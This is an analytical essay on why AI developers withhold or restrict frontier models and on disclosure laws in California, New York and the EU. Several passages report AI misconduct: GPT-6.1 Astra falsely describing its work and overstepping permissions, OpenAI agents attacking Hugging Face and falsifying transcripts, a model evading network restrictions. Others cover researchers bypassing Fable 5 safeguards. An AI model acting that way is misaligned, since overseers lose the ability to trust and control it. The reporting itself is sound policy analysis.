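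Partner access lets a developer help some outsiders without selling the model to everyone. Anthropic started Glasswing in April with eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations joined them.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

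Anthropic did not name the new partners, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries involved. Analytics Insight mentioned reports that Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were taking part. Without an official list, outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic applied its criterion.

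The early partners paid little at first. If about 50 organisations had shared Anthropic's $100 million in credits equally, each would have received about $2 million of free use. After that, the price was $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. A thorough search can cost much more. Many smaller firms could have afforded a basic scan, but they went without because Anthropic had not admitted them.

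The best defence of this choice is that repairing widely used software also protects people outside Glasswing. If Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone's software, every owner who installs the update benefits. A developer that trusts only a few dozen organisations with a dangerous model will protect the most people by choosing those whose code runs on the most machines. Anthropic also expected partners to share what they learned as far as they could.

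But many of the same companies also gained privately. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and could use a tool that smaller security firms could not get. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which benefited the bank and its customer but didn't make anyone else's software safer. Tech Jacks Solutions asked who governs a coalition whose members compete with one another. In practice Anthropic governed it, though it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

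Anthropic also gained, because its partners would eventually have to pay for the model, though Mint thought that might be worth it. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, including $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation. The credits had a face value 25 times the cash total, though they presumably cost Anthropic less. Volunteers were struggling to check and fix the flaws that Mythos found, so more cash and fewer credits might have protected more people.

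The defence seems to justify the choice of the first 50 partners better than it justifies keeping the group small. In June Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them, at most one for every thousand that Anthropic expected to need them. Microsoft's repairs to Windows did not fix flaws in software written specially for a hospital, so somebody had to scan that code too.

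### One model sold in two forms

A version with safeguards can reach many more people. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5.

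Both models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the $3,750 scan would now cost $1,500. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. The safeguards therefore took very little away from most customers, but much more from biologists, because Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to lift those limits for a few selected researchers.

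Seven days before the launch, Anthropic repeated that, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards for such a release. On 9 June it called its own safeguards "robust enough", but it didn't explain what had changed in that week. It had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, and the earlier post may have gone out before the last tests were finished.

The tests were encouraging but not conclusive. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that would unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent all such tricks, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30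 days.

In the system card for both models, Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Because of the general release, it also considered the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. It still judged the overall risk of serious harm from misalignment to be very low.

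### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a limit on helping people build frontier AI. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips or the software that spreads training across many computers. Anthropic described this limit in the system card but did not mention it in the launch announcement, which listed the classifiers for the other subjects.

The original version made the model's answers worse instead of blocking them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the methods from the system card, which included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, and making small changes to the model through extra training. Users got no notice of these changes, although Fable 5 told them when it passed on a question about hacking or biology.

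Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's machine learning work without telling the user. The technology blogger Robert Scoble wrote that he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major new model. Anthropic kept the restriction but quickly changed how it worked, and revised the system card on 11 June. A flagged request would now go to an Opus model or be refused, and Anthropic would tell the user in either case.

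Ball was right about the secrecy. A researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or the model had given deliberately poor help. Anthropic may have feared that people who knew about a block would reword their requests until one got through. But the risk was the same for requests about hacking, where it had chosen to notify users.

Anthropic's main safety argument was that Fable 5 could help other companies build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but classifiers also stop some companies that would ignore the ban. Anthropic said the limit was narrow and should not affect most AI research. It also said it was uncertain how severe the danger was.

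The competitive objection is that Anthropic was blocking the uses that would help its rivals catch up, while its own staff used Mythos 5 for AI work. *Behold Mythos!* compares this to Microsoft forbidding Windows developers to build competitors to its own applications. Anthropic described special access for cybersecurity defenders and biologists in its launch announcement, but nothing similar for AI developers. It also called the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in the system card's table of contents.

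The safety argument is convincing only if Fable 5 noticeably speeds up AI development and Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back. Anthropic wrote in the same system card that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, though a smaller boost to many companies could still matter. Anthropic's test breaches and the gap in its contractor filters make the claim that it is more careful harder to accept on trust. If the worry is the overall pace of AI development, Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5 also adds to that pace. Restricting only other people's use gives Anthropic part of the advantage of exclusive use, even though the model is on sale.

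### Why Fable 5 went off sale after three days

On Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government used export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreigners. It was responding to a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

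The government ordered that foreigners lose access to both models, and Anthropic then turned them off for everyone because it decided this was the only way to comply. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time.

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also said that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

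If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the Amazon method gave attackers nothing they could not already get from available models. A short suspension would still have been defensible, because officials could not know at first how far the bypass went. It is harder to see why the suspension had to last almost three weeks. But Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders know Anthropic's side much better than the government's.

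The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so withdrawing a model from the market would not have been enough to comply if they had kept using it. A government can therefore use export controls to restrict a company's internal use of a model as well as its sales.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model worse than before, with even basic biology questions blocked.

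### What governments received

In April, Anthropic had briefed US officials and offered them help. After the suspension, it promised them much more. It said it would give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It would also share information about serious jailbreaks, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research.

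*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that senior officials were debating steps for companies to follow before releasing their most powerful models. Within a few months of hearing about a withheld model, the US government was influencing when companies could release one.

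The government also stood to lose from Glasswing. Mint pointed out that the United States has long kept some software flaws secret to use against its adversaries, and that Glasswing could repair those flaws. Early access might partly make up for this if officials could use the models to look for new flaws. Anthropic described the access as a way to test models and safeguards, so an outside check on how agencies used it would be valuable.

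Foreign governments were in a weaker position. Their organisations could join Glasswing, but the US government shut them out in one evening on 12 June. When it lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with US officials to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong reason to build their own frontier models. If they do, restricting access will have increased the number of developers that must keep a dangerous model under control.

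### Admission by tier

OpenAI also divided access to GPT-6 Astra. In September it began offering customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public got most of the model's usefulness. OpenAI decided whom to trust with the rest.

In October Anthropic replaced invitations with a system of applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

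- Defense Access covers work such as analysing harmful software and responding to attacks. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find its weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and aircraft software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

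This is an improvement for people who had no way into Glasswing. Independent researchers and maintainers of small open-source projects can now apply, and anyone can read the conditions. Anthropic accepts small testing firms without formal accreditation if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work.

The original partners still have an advantage. Anthropic is moving all existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, while newcomers have to explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid at this level also has to accept a review involving the US government, which may be uncomfortable if its country has poor relations with the United States.

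Access tiers mainly address misuse by people. They help less if the model does something nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A carefully chosen security team could still give such a model access to a power company's network. The developer therefore has to test how the model behaves as well as vet the people who ask to use it.

### Selling products instead of the model

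Under an idea Mills reported, a company would sell only products built with its strongest model. Customers would never interact with the model directly and would see only what the product gave them, which would make distillation and many jailbreaks harder.

Something close to this already exists in computer security. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's hacking abilities to defenders through its security partners' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Under the October rules, a security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf if its staff check the results and the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A firm can also apply to sell a defensive product, but Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers direct the model.

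For some purposes, people can get nearly all of a model's benefit from its output, without using the model themselves. A hospital that buys a scan of its network needs a list of real flaws and help fixing them, but it does not need to talk to the model that found them. Readers of a computer-checked proof like Alpöge's do not need access to the model either.

Other customers would lose much more. Suppose a company uses a withheld model to sell a protein design service, because drug makers will pay well for it. A chemist has an unusual idea for making fertiliser with less energy, which the service does not cover. She could try the idea in an afternoon if she had access to the model. Instead, she has to persuade the company to build a product for her, without being able to find out whether the model would help.

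The company would also choose the subjects, set the prices and decide which results to keep for itself. It might produce excellent medicines and software this way, and the public would benefit from them. But outsiders would rarely find uses that the company had not thought of, and they would learn little about the model's faults. The public would miss most of the learning that Altman and Sutskever hope for.

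A company could reduce this loss by setting aside some of the model's time for outside researchers. Observatories allocate telescope time in a similar way, with a committee choosing among astronomers' proposals. The chemist could submit her question, the company's staff could run it under supervision, and she could publish the result. If the company alone picked the proposals, it could reject those that might help a competitor, so outside scientists would need a say in the selection.

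## How can outsiders tell caution from self-interest?

Suppose two companies each build a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and each lets only its own staff use it. One company fears what attackers would do with the model, and the other wants a head start on its rivals. Both announce that the model is too dangerous to sell. Because the companies act the same way and give the same reason, outsiders cannot tell which one is being cautious.

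A company can also have both motives. Its safety team may want to withhold the model because it is dangerous, its research director because it is useful, and its finance director because it is expensive to run.

The company's other behaviour helps outsiders tell caution from self-interest only if a cautious company would be more likely to behave that way than a selfish one. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that a cautious company would withhold the model 90% of the time and a selfish one 60% of the time. Learning that the company has withheld the model then raises the chance that the company is cautious from 50% to only 60%.

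The outsider then learns whether the company has also forbidden its researchers to use the model to build the next one. If half of cautious companies would do that but only 5% of selfish ones, finding such a ban raises the chance that the company is cautious to 94%. Finding no ban lowers it to 44%, because half of cautious companies wouldn't have one either. So passing a demanding test is strong evidence of caution, but failing it is only weak evidence of selfishness. An easy test soon stops being useful, because a selfish company can learn what outsiders look for and do it too.

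### What to look for

A company can say in advance which test results would make it withhold a model. If it later withholds a model with those results, it probably didn't invent the danger to suit its plans. But the company usually writes the criterion, runs the tests and interprets the results itself, so it can make the criterion too vague to bind it. A company without a criterion may still be acting in good faith, because a new danger can appear before anyone has written a rule for it. Anthropic's rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

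Limits on the company's own use are better evidence of caution, because they reduce the benefit of exclusive use. They matter most when the company says it cannot control the model, since a company that fears only misuse by outsiders could still use the model heavily itself. But outsiders have to take the company's word for most of these limits. In August Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, but customers cannot check whether those controls work.

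A company that says it is withholding a model for safety is more believable if it gives up money to do so. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". But the net cost is hard to work out. Suppose a withheld model would have earned $200 million a month. The computers that would have served customers now do research worth $150 million a month to the company, and keeping the model from rivals is worth another $80 million. The company seems to be giving up $200 million a month but is $30 million better off. Outsiders can estimate the lost sales from prices and past revenue, but they can hardly estimate the other two figures.

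A company worried about a particular danger should also be able to say what would make release acceptable. It might promise to release the model once outside testers fail to get past its safeguards. But a selfish company could set conditions it never expects to meet, or make itself the only judge of them, and an honest company may be unable to state useful conditions because it doesn't know how to fix the problem. A general promise to release the model is weaker evidence than specific conditions. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August over hacking concerns, it said only that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

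Outside experts can confirm that a model is dangerous, but not that the danger is why the company withheld it. Their assessments also depend on what evidence they can get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, a sample METR criticised as small. METR could check the survey against its own measurements and what it had learned from the model's public use. When a model is kept for exclusive use, outsiders have no evidence from public use.

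### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which it disclosed Model 2, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use", but said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

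The capability figures, as quoted by thezvi, differ a good deal between general ability and research. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the scores were:

| Model | Score on the researcher test |
|---|---|
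| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, so a difference of four or five points may mean little. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss. But Anthropic was less confident in its overall assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

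Accounts conflict over why Anthropic withheld Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it was an exploratory model, never meant for release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* attributes the decision to concerns about misalignment and hacking. That page is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, and it carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report, so the summary may have wrongly combined two separate pieces of news.

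thezvi suggests some other reasons. Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to other AI developers. He guesses that Anthropic did not give it the broad range of skills that a commercial model needs, which would explain its modest score on the general index.

Anthropic's own explanation is the best supported. People who praise Anthropic for withholding Model 2 out of caution are therefore giving it credit it did not claim. But the explanation doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company would want to keep its rivals from using a model that is unusually good at AI research. The word "exploratory" suggests an experiment, but staff were using Model 2 heavily in their daily work. Anthropic may have trained it as an experiment and then found it useful. Dated plans from before the training would help settle the question.

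One analyst, who goes by ChrisGPT, told Axios that continuing at full speed while others slowed down would probably help Anthropic be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A gain of 1.5 points on a general index is weak evidence for that prediction, but the researcher test is stronger evidence.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing Model 2. thezvi had been sceptical of these reports but was won over by how much alarming information this one contained, including the lapse in the contractors' biological filters. A company interested only in its image would have had good reason to leave that out. But thezvi's praise assumes that Anthropic did not omit something worse. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the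 report but had not.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the newspaper.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

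GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, but it also showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency of earlier models to give up before finishing a hard task. An agent needs persistence to be useful, but a persistent agent may treat a limit on its permissions as another obstacle to overcome. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance.

OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model while it investigated why the behaviour had got worse, and this work could shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. By 26 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The name suggests, but doesn't prove, that this model was developed from GPT-6.1. If it was, the public waited about two months for a corrected version.

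It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar when it releases models to users. This leaves open whether the bar is lower for internal use. OpenAI had just paused tool use by its most capable models after a different model got around its network restrictions, but the accounts do not establish whether the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

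Safety and commercial interest both favored the cancellation, so outsiders can learn little from it about what OpenAI would do if the two conflicted. Customers would not want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, so a selfish company might have made the same choice. The decision does suggest caution, because OpenAI probably lost sales and certainly lost an announcement at its own conference.

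### Applying the tests

The table compares these two decisions with Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview and its limits on using Fable 5 for frontier AI research. "Unknown" means the public accounts discussed here do not settle the point.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Model 2 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fable 5's research limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion stated in advance | No; Anthropic's policy did not require withholding | Unknown | OpenAI had a safety bar, but the pass mark is unknown | Unknown |
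| Limits on the company's own use | A 24-hour review before wide internal use | Better-controlled settings at first, then heavy use | Unknown | Staff could use Mythos 5 for AI research |
| Real cost to the company | Lost sales, partly offset by publicity | Unknown, probably small | A cancelled launch; the amount is unknown | Angry customers, offset by a possible advantage over rivals |
| Conditions for release | Yes, stronger safeguards | None; no plans to release | Better behaviour, with no published standard | Unknown |
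| Outside confirmation of the danger | Yes, AISI tested its hacking | Unknown; Anthropic named no danger as its reason | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence of caution is strongest for Mythos Preview. Outsiders confirmed the danger, and Anthropic released a safeguarded model of the same class within nine weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic also gained from the delay, but the delay was short and had a stated purpose.

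Caution is least convincing as an explanation for Fable 5's research limits, which did not affect Anthropic's own AI research. A company that sincerely thinks it is more careful than its rivals might want to slow only them, but a selfish company would want the same thing.

A total score for each decision would be misleading because so many answers are unknown. Model 2 would score poorly partly because Anthropic never said it was withholding the model for safety, so outsiders had no claimed danger to confirm.

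### A promise its author can revise

A criterion stated in advance is worth less if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. From its early versions, for example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone the result that all of them might want. The total danger depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It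 therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not follow the recommendations alone.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Broadly, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or if it contributes to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong precautions, Anthropic also promises to match them, and to delay if it has to catch up.

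There is some logic in Anthropic's promising to delay only when it has a clear lead. If it were two months ahead of a careless rival and paused for six, the rival would overtake it after two months. If it were eight months ahead, it could pause for six and stay ahead. But this makes the promise strongest when a delay would least harm Anthropic's competitive position, and Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is. In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for faster research. It could still reasonably argue, given OpenAI's recent mathematical results, that its lead is not clear enough to require a delay.

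In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

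GovAI is right if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway. But the embarrassment of breaking a promise in public helps make it binding. Anthropic avoided much of that embarrassment by revising the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and keeping its competitive position.

The rewrite took effect the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. This may well be a coincidence, since a comprehensive rewrite must have begun earlier, but outsiders cannot know whether the model influenced it. Six weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public though no rule required it to, so losing the pledge did not stop the company from being cautious about release.

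Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Some changes strengthened outside checks, such as one letting the Trust request reviews. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was always free to pause, even when the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification did not commit Anthropic to using it.

The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research so that it would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic argued that progress might then continue at its existing pace, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but the change also gave Anthropic a way to use AI heavily in research without crossing the threshold. Five weeks later, Anthropic reported that it had not crossed the threshold, though it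 might have reached the same conclusion under the earlier wording.

thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous despite staying below it. So far he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. He still wants them to honour thresholds that seem mistaken in a particular case, because a company rushing to release a model will find it easy to persuade itself that the rule shouldn't apply.

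A criterion has some value even if Anthropic can revise it. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have to propose each change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also has to publish the new version and record what changed, so outsiders can compare the versions and ask why a rule became weaker. But Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand. A notice period of several months would make it much harder to change a rule in response to a particular model.

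### Does the motive matter?

For some purposes, the motive makes no difference. Even if Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview only for publicity, the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox would still be fixed. And even if everyone involved with Model 2 was sincere, Anthropic's researchers would still have had a better tool than their competitors could buy. A sincere leader may even be harder to stop, because employees who share the leader's fears are less likely to question a decision that concentrates power.

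The motive matters more for predicting what a company will do next. Suppose a company is withholding a model, a rival releases one just as dangerous, and the company's customers begin to leave. If it withheld the model only to protect a research lead, it has lost much of its reason to continue and may release the model before the safeguards are ready. A cautious company might wait and accept the losses. But even a correct judgement of a company's motives could soon be out of date. Executives leave, competitors catch up and, since November, Anthropic has had public shareholders, who may be less willing to accept such losses.

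## What do companies have to disclose about internal use, and what should they disclose?

Companies know most of what outsiders would need to judge a withheld model, such as who uses it, for what work and under which limits. California makes them report some of this to the state, and New York is about to. The European Union may also require it, depending on how officials and courts interpret its AI Act. Most of these reports are confidential, and the laws mainly address catastrophes rather than the advantages of exclusive use.

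### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Every three months, such a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot get them through the state's public records law.

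The developer has to explain in its public safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, protects unreleased model weights, and reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally". It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model does not count. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview, because its partners used the model to find flaws in their own software. Only Anthropic's staff used Model 2, so the company did not have to publish such a report on it.

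The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the smallest company with these duties, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to what used to be voluntary promises. But the developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

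The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could therefore send complete summaries without mentioning that its model had put it a year ahead of its rivals or written its lobbying material.

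Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly qualify. It apparently injured nobody, and there is no public sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found small falsifications in the agents' transcripts, so lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report.

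### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found the act's provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. Large developers will send the state confidential summaries every quarter and, as in California, will have to publish a report on a model only when outsiders get access to it.

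New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. But the act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It also lacks California's new protection for employees who report dangers, though that protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

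Neither state makes an independent auditor check the summaries. Illinois's SB 315 addresses that problem through audits.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The code's safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could do harm on a very large scale.

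*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes several measures from the code that are relevant to internal use. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it, including to develop other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. These reporting requirements come closer to addressing research advantage than anything in the American laws.

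| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers reports on internal use | A large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market, which may include some internal use |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
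| What the public sees | The developer's safety framework, but not the summaries | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European fine is likely to trouble a large company. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

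### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

According to Kwon and Casper, a company must give the AI Office a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For a model kept for internal use, officials mainly receive the company's general safety framework. How much a company must disclose about a withheld model therefore depends largely on whether the model can legally count as "on the market".

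The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it do useful work. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place a system on the market or "put it into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

Pistillo argues that internal use can still bring a model under the Act. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent has arguably done that. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model until someone has connected it to other software, so this would cover nearly every model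 that a company uses heavily.

The Act may also apply if a developer runs the system in America and its European staff use the output. Pistillo points out that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on its strongest ones.

The main counterargument is that the EU AI Act's drafters wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models. The Act also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or ..." to others and does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, though it seems to be the best argument against him.

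Two other exceptions matter less. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so it no longer applies once the company's staff start to rely on the system. The other covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exception narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately.

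He separates the two kinds of research by borrowing from the EU's law on chemicals, which limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's chips train products faster would not. He admits the analogy is imperfect, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

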